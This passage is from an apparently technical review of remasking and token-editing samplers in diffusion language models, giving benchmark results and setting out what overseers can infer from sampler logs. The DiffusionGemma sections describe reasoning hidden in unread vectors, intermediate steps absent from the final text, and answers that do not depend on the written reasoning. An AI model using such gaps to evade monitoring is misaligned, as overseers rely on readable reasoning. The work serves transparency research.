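where $p(x^j)$ is the token's current probability, $a_j$ is the attention it receives from masked positions, and $b_j$ is the attention it pays to newly filled ones. Uncertain tokens that much of the unwritten text depends on therefore come first. A high $b_j$ counts against a token because its stored state is probably about to go out of date. With 100 visible tokens, of which 25 score above the average, COVER checks five. Most tokens that it leaves alone at a given step have not passed a check at that step.

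### Does the remasking improve the answers?

Frković and colleagues compared all three samplers with Fast-dLLM, which never remasks. They ran LLaDA and Dream on GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP, always choosing the most likely token and using a canvas of 256 positions. For each sampler, they tried several settings and took the best accuracy.

| Average change from Fast-dLLM (points) | LLaDA, blocks of 32 | Dream, blocks of 32 | LLaDA, blocks of 128 | Dream, blocks of 128 |
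| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WINO | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| COVER | −0.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −5.7 |

With blocks of 32, the usual length, WINO's gains were small compared with the statistical error. Saber made no difference to Dream on average with short blocks, and with long blocks it did slightly worse than Fast-dLLM on both models. WINO helped with long blocks, but it still scored lower with them than Fast-dLLM did with short blocks. It took up to 1.3 times as long as Fast-dLLM with short blocks and 1.7 times with long ones.

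Hong and colleagues reported much larger gains, such as a rise from 73.2% to 75.8% on GSM8K while cutting the number of steps from 256 to 42. But they used blocks of 128, where confidence rules do badly anyway, and compared their method mainly with a sampler that fills one position per step. Some of the gains therefore came from the threshold for filling positions, not from remasking.

Remasking was more useful on top of dUltra, whose learned planner decides at random which positions to fill. Adding WINO's check raised accuracy by about 3.2 points on average and required only about two extra forward passes. Random choices presumably leave more bad tokens to repair, and dUltra also fills positions faster than Fast-dLLM.

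### Most remasked tokens return

Xiang and colleagues call it a flip-flop when a sampler remasks a token and then fills in the same one again. In tests by Frković and colleagues, 75% to 90% of WINO's remaskings were flip-flops on LLaDA, and 80% to 95% were on Dream.

Inaccurate scores aren't the reason. Predictions from the shadow masks matched the true leave-one-out predictions on the top token more than 96% of the time. A version of WINO that used the true scores was no more accurate, though it needed about 14 times as many forward passes. WINO therefore erases roughly the same tokens as an exact check would, and the network then predicts those tokens again.

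WINO's thresholds make it inevitable that some erased tokens come back unchanged. If the remasking threshold is 0.8, WINO erases a token with a leave-one-out confidence of 0.7, even though no other token can have more than 0.3. A sampler that always takes the most likely token will then put the same one back unless the context changes first. COVER would have kept it. But when Frković and colleagues changed WINO to remask only tokens that were no longer the top prediction, accuracy stayed about the same, so these needless erasures don't explain why remasking helps so little.

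Frković and colleagues also tested whether the surrounding text was responsible, since words written after a token may depend on it and lead the network to restore it once it is erased. But erasing neighbouring tokens as well, or tokens filled at about the same time, didn't lower the flip-flop rate and often raised it. Sampling the replacement at temperature 1 lowered the rate only slightly. They conclude that the limit is the network, not the remasking rule.

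Xiang and colleagues counted revisions on HumanEval and MATH-500. Multiplying the number of revisions by the share that changed the token gives the number of real changes per answer:

| | Saber | WINO | COVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA: revisions per answer | 64.5 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| LLaDA: share that changed the token | 0.6% | 11.0% | 77.7% |
| LLaDA: real changes per answer | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
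| Dream: revisions per answer | 81.3 | 26.1 | 0.2 |
| Dream: share that changed the token | 1.0% | 3.3% | 76.3% |
| Dream: real changes per answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

COVER's percentages are high partly because it doesn't count a check that confirms a token as a revision, whereas WINO may erase and restore that same token, which counts as one. The samplers differ far less in the number of real changes than in the number of revisions. Each makes at most about two real changes per answer, few enough for a person to read them all.

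### What an overseer can infer from each event

A remasking by WINO does point to a place where the model was unsure. Frković and colleagues measured entropy at the first and last filling of each position, with LLaDA at a temperature of 0.8:

| Average entropy (nats) | MATH-500, first filling | MATH-500, last filling | HumanEval, first filling | HumanEval, last filling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
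| All positions | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Remasked positions | 1.15 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 0.55 |

WINO remasked only about 4% of positions. On MATH-500, the entropy at these positions was at first equivalent to an even choice among 3.2 tokens, and at last to a choice among 1.5, which is less uncertain than the average position. So the sampler was in doubt when it first filled these positions, and later text mostly removed that doubt. Logging the first entropies would have identified many of the same positions without any remasking. An overseer can learn much less from a remasking under Saber, since that sampler must always erase something. A remasking under COVER is more informative because it occurs only when the network's top prediction differs from the token on the canvas and that prediction's confidence isn't high.

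In a flip-flop, the network predicts the same token again after remasking it, usually with more text in view. This mildly supports the token and isn't a sign of a bad answer. In LLaDA's GSM8K runs, 74.6% of remaskings were flip-flops when the final answer was right and 77.9% when it was wrong, and on MBPP both figures were 81.9%. Because these are shares of all remaskings, wrong answers might still contain more remaskings in total, in which case the total would be a useful warning.

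A flip-flop also doesn't show that the token is correct, since leave-one-out confidence only measures how well a token fits the words around it. In *Targeted Remasking*, Yao gave LLaDA2.1-mini the sentence "I went to _ and visited the _ Tower" with different words in the first gap. The network gave "Eiffel" 0.97 when the first word was "France", and "Tokyo" 0.91 when it was "Japan". If a text about Paris contained both "Japan" and "Tokyo" by mistake, each word would probably keep the other's score high, so checking them one at a time would miss the error.

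A real change is the rarest event and usually the most worth reading. It means the network came to prefer a different token after the sampler filled in other positions, so an overseer can look at the tokens added in between. In the question about the siblings, those tokens were the working. But when the sampler draws tokens at random, a change may only reflect a different draw.

Remasking also makes repeated answers more alike. At a temperature of 0.8, WINO raised the chance that a single attempt was right by about 2.6 points, but it raised the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right by only 0.7 points. Agreement between WINO runs is therefore probably somewhat weaker evidence than the same agreement between Fast-dLLM runs.

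### Models that edit visible tokens

LLaDA2.1 can swap one visible token for another without masking the position first. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, trained it both to fill masks and to restore text in which random tokens had replaced the right ones. Its output at a visible position is therefore much more meaningful than LLaDA's. If $v_i$ is the top prediction at position $i$ and $x$ the current canvas, the sampler writes $v_i$ there in two cases:

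$$x^i \text{ is a mask and } p_\theta(v_i\mid x)>\tau_{\text{mask}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad x^i\neq v_i \text{ and } p_\theta(v_i\mid x)>\tau_{\text{edit}}.$$

A low $\tau_{\text{mask}}$ gives a fast, rough draft that depends more on editing. For the 100-billion-parameter model, the fast setting filled 5.9 tokens per forward pass and averaged 72.3 across the benchmarks, while the careful setting filled 3.6 and averaged 73.5.

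When a sampler can edit visible tokens, a token's commitment step is the step of its last change. In the basic version of LLaDA2.1, we can't identify that step until the sampler finishes the block. LLaDA2.1 also has an optional mode that goes back to earlier blocks after writing new ones, and in that mode every commitment step remains uncertain until the sampler stops revising the text.

With Yao's edit threshold of 0.5, an edit shows that the network gave more than half of the probability to a different token. That is stronger evidence against the old token than most WINO remaskings provide. The absence of an edit shows very little. In the sentence "He felt very purple.", LLaDA2.1-mini gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but the word stayed because the most probable alternatives, "sad" and "happy", were below the threshold at 0.12 and 0.11.

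An edit can also replace a correct token with a wrong one. On a reading-comprehension question whose answer was 857, the sampler had filled in the 8 while the other two digits were still masked. The network then gave 6 a probability of 0.64, and the sampler changed the answer to 657. When Yao made the sampler remask the 8 instead of replacing it, the first digit stayed masked until the 5 and the 7 were visible, and the network then gave 8 a probability of 0.94.

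Yao tested this kind of remasking on 12 benchmarks, erasing any visible token whose probability fell below 0.3. Most scores hardly changed, though HumanEval+ fell from 64% to 61% and accuracy on the Chinese maths problems in CMath rose from 82.3% to 88.3%. With editing, the model had got 194 of 1,098 CMath problems wrong. In 155 of those, it reached the right answer in its reasoning but gave a different final answer, often with a digit added (18 became 188) or lost (32 became 2). Remasking cut these mismatches to 91 and barely changed the number of reasoning errors.

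Those errors may be less common in normal use. Bie and colleagues report about 95% on CMath for the same model, well above Yao's score even after the improvement. Yao suggests that different prompts or methods of extracting answers may explain such gaps. Still, an overseer has good reason to compare the final answer with the reasoning, because someone who read only the reasoning in these cases would have found nothing wrong.

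### Training a model to find its own mistakes

Random replacement tokens imitate real errors poorly, because real errors tend to be plausible. In Yao's tower sentence, "Japan" in the first gap led the network to a particular wrong answer, whereas "banana" lowered the probability of "Eiffel" to 0.33 without doing so. Several newer methods therefore train on errors more like the model's own, or train a separate score for finding them. By Yao's account, ProSeCo adds a loss that teaches the model to recover from its own mistakes, PRISM fine-tunes a small add-on for self-correction, and RemeDi uses reinforcement learning to produce a score for each token, which is used to decide whether to remask it.

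Such a score could suit an overseer better than token confidence, because it is meant to separate tokens to keep from tokens to remask. But as with the learned planners, what it measures depends on how the model was trained. If training rewards correct final answers, a model might learn to remask a good token because doing so helps with the words around it. An overseer would first need to test how often tokens with bad scores are wrong.

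### DiffusionGemma, where every token can change

DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind based on the autoregressive Gemma 4, has no masks at all. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe its sampler:

1. The canvas starts as a row of random tokens.
2. At each step the network predicts every position, and the sampler draws a token for each one. It keeps the draws at low-entropy positions, using EB-Sampler's rule, and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
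3. The next forward pass receives this canvas and also a vector for each position, which blends the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
4. The sampler stops when entropy is low and the predictions no longer change, usually after 12 to 16 steps, and writes the most likely token at every position. For longer texts, the finished canvas becomes part of the prompt for the next one.

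The sampler can keep a token at one step and replace it at the next. Strictly speaking, it commits all the tokens on a canvas together when it stops, so their commitment order contains no information. A more useful measure is the step after which a position's top prediction stops changing, like the $T_{\text{stab}}$ defined earlier. An overseer has to log the predictions to find this step, because an odd word on the canvas may be random noise that the network never predicted.

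Another difficulty is that a person can't directly read the vectors passed between steps. Engels and colleagues measured "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything readable. Over 48 steps, DiffusionGemma's depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

To see which figure is fairer, the researchers kept only the tokens in each vector with a probability of at least 0.03. Performance on maths, science and coding benchmarks stayed the same. On 800 ordinary user prompts, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at the same position or a nearby one, even at the first steps. The vectors therefore seem to consist mostly of readable guesses about the text. In follow-up experiments with a gentler sampler and twice as many steps,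 performance stayed high with only the most likely token kept at each position.

Lower-ranked predictions occasionally affect the output, though. When researchers in the follow-up asked the model for a palindrome made of whole words, it first favoured a phrase about falling leaves and then switched to "All for one and one for all." The switch didn't happen if they removed the second phrase's probability while it was still lower than the first's. A log of only the top predictions would not have shown this cause.

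Engels and colleagues also followed individual answers step by step. In one example, they asked the network how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 3 the network was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 the most likely two-digit answer. At step 4 its top prediction was 9, and by step 7, with the reasoning filled in, the prediction had changed to 8, the correct answer. In other cases an early wrong answer stayed in place, often because correcting it would have moved all the words after it.

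Confidence can also be low at every position when a word is very likely to appear somewhere in the text. When the network was asked for a function that checks brackets, it spread probability for the word "bracket" over many neighbouring positions before concentrating it on one. If a word has a probability of 0.3 at each of three positions, it may be almost certain to appear, even though confidence at each position is low.

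Some reasoning steps appear in a log of the model's predictions but not in the final text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold".

Even so, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 in tests of whether a second model could read the reasoning and answer and detect what had influenced the output. It may have helped that DiffusionGemma's responses in these tests ran over many canvases, which it writes one after another from left to right.

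The follow-up experiments also compared the step at which an answer settled with how much it depended on the written reasoning. The researchers replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens fixed, and checked whether the answer changed. Answers that stayed the same had usually settled before the reasoning did and tended to be for easier problems, while answers that changed had mostly settled after it. On the problems tested, an answer settling early was therefore a sign that it didn't depend on the written reasoning.
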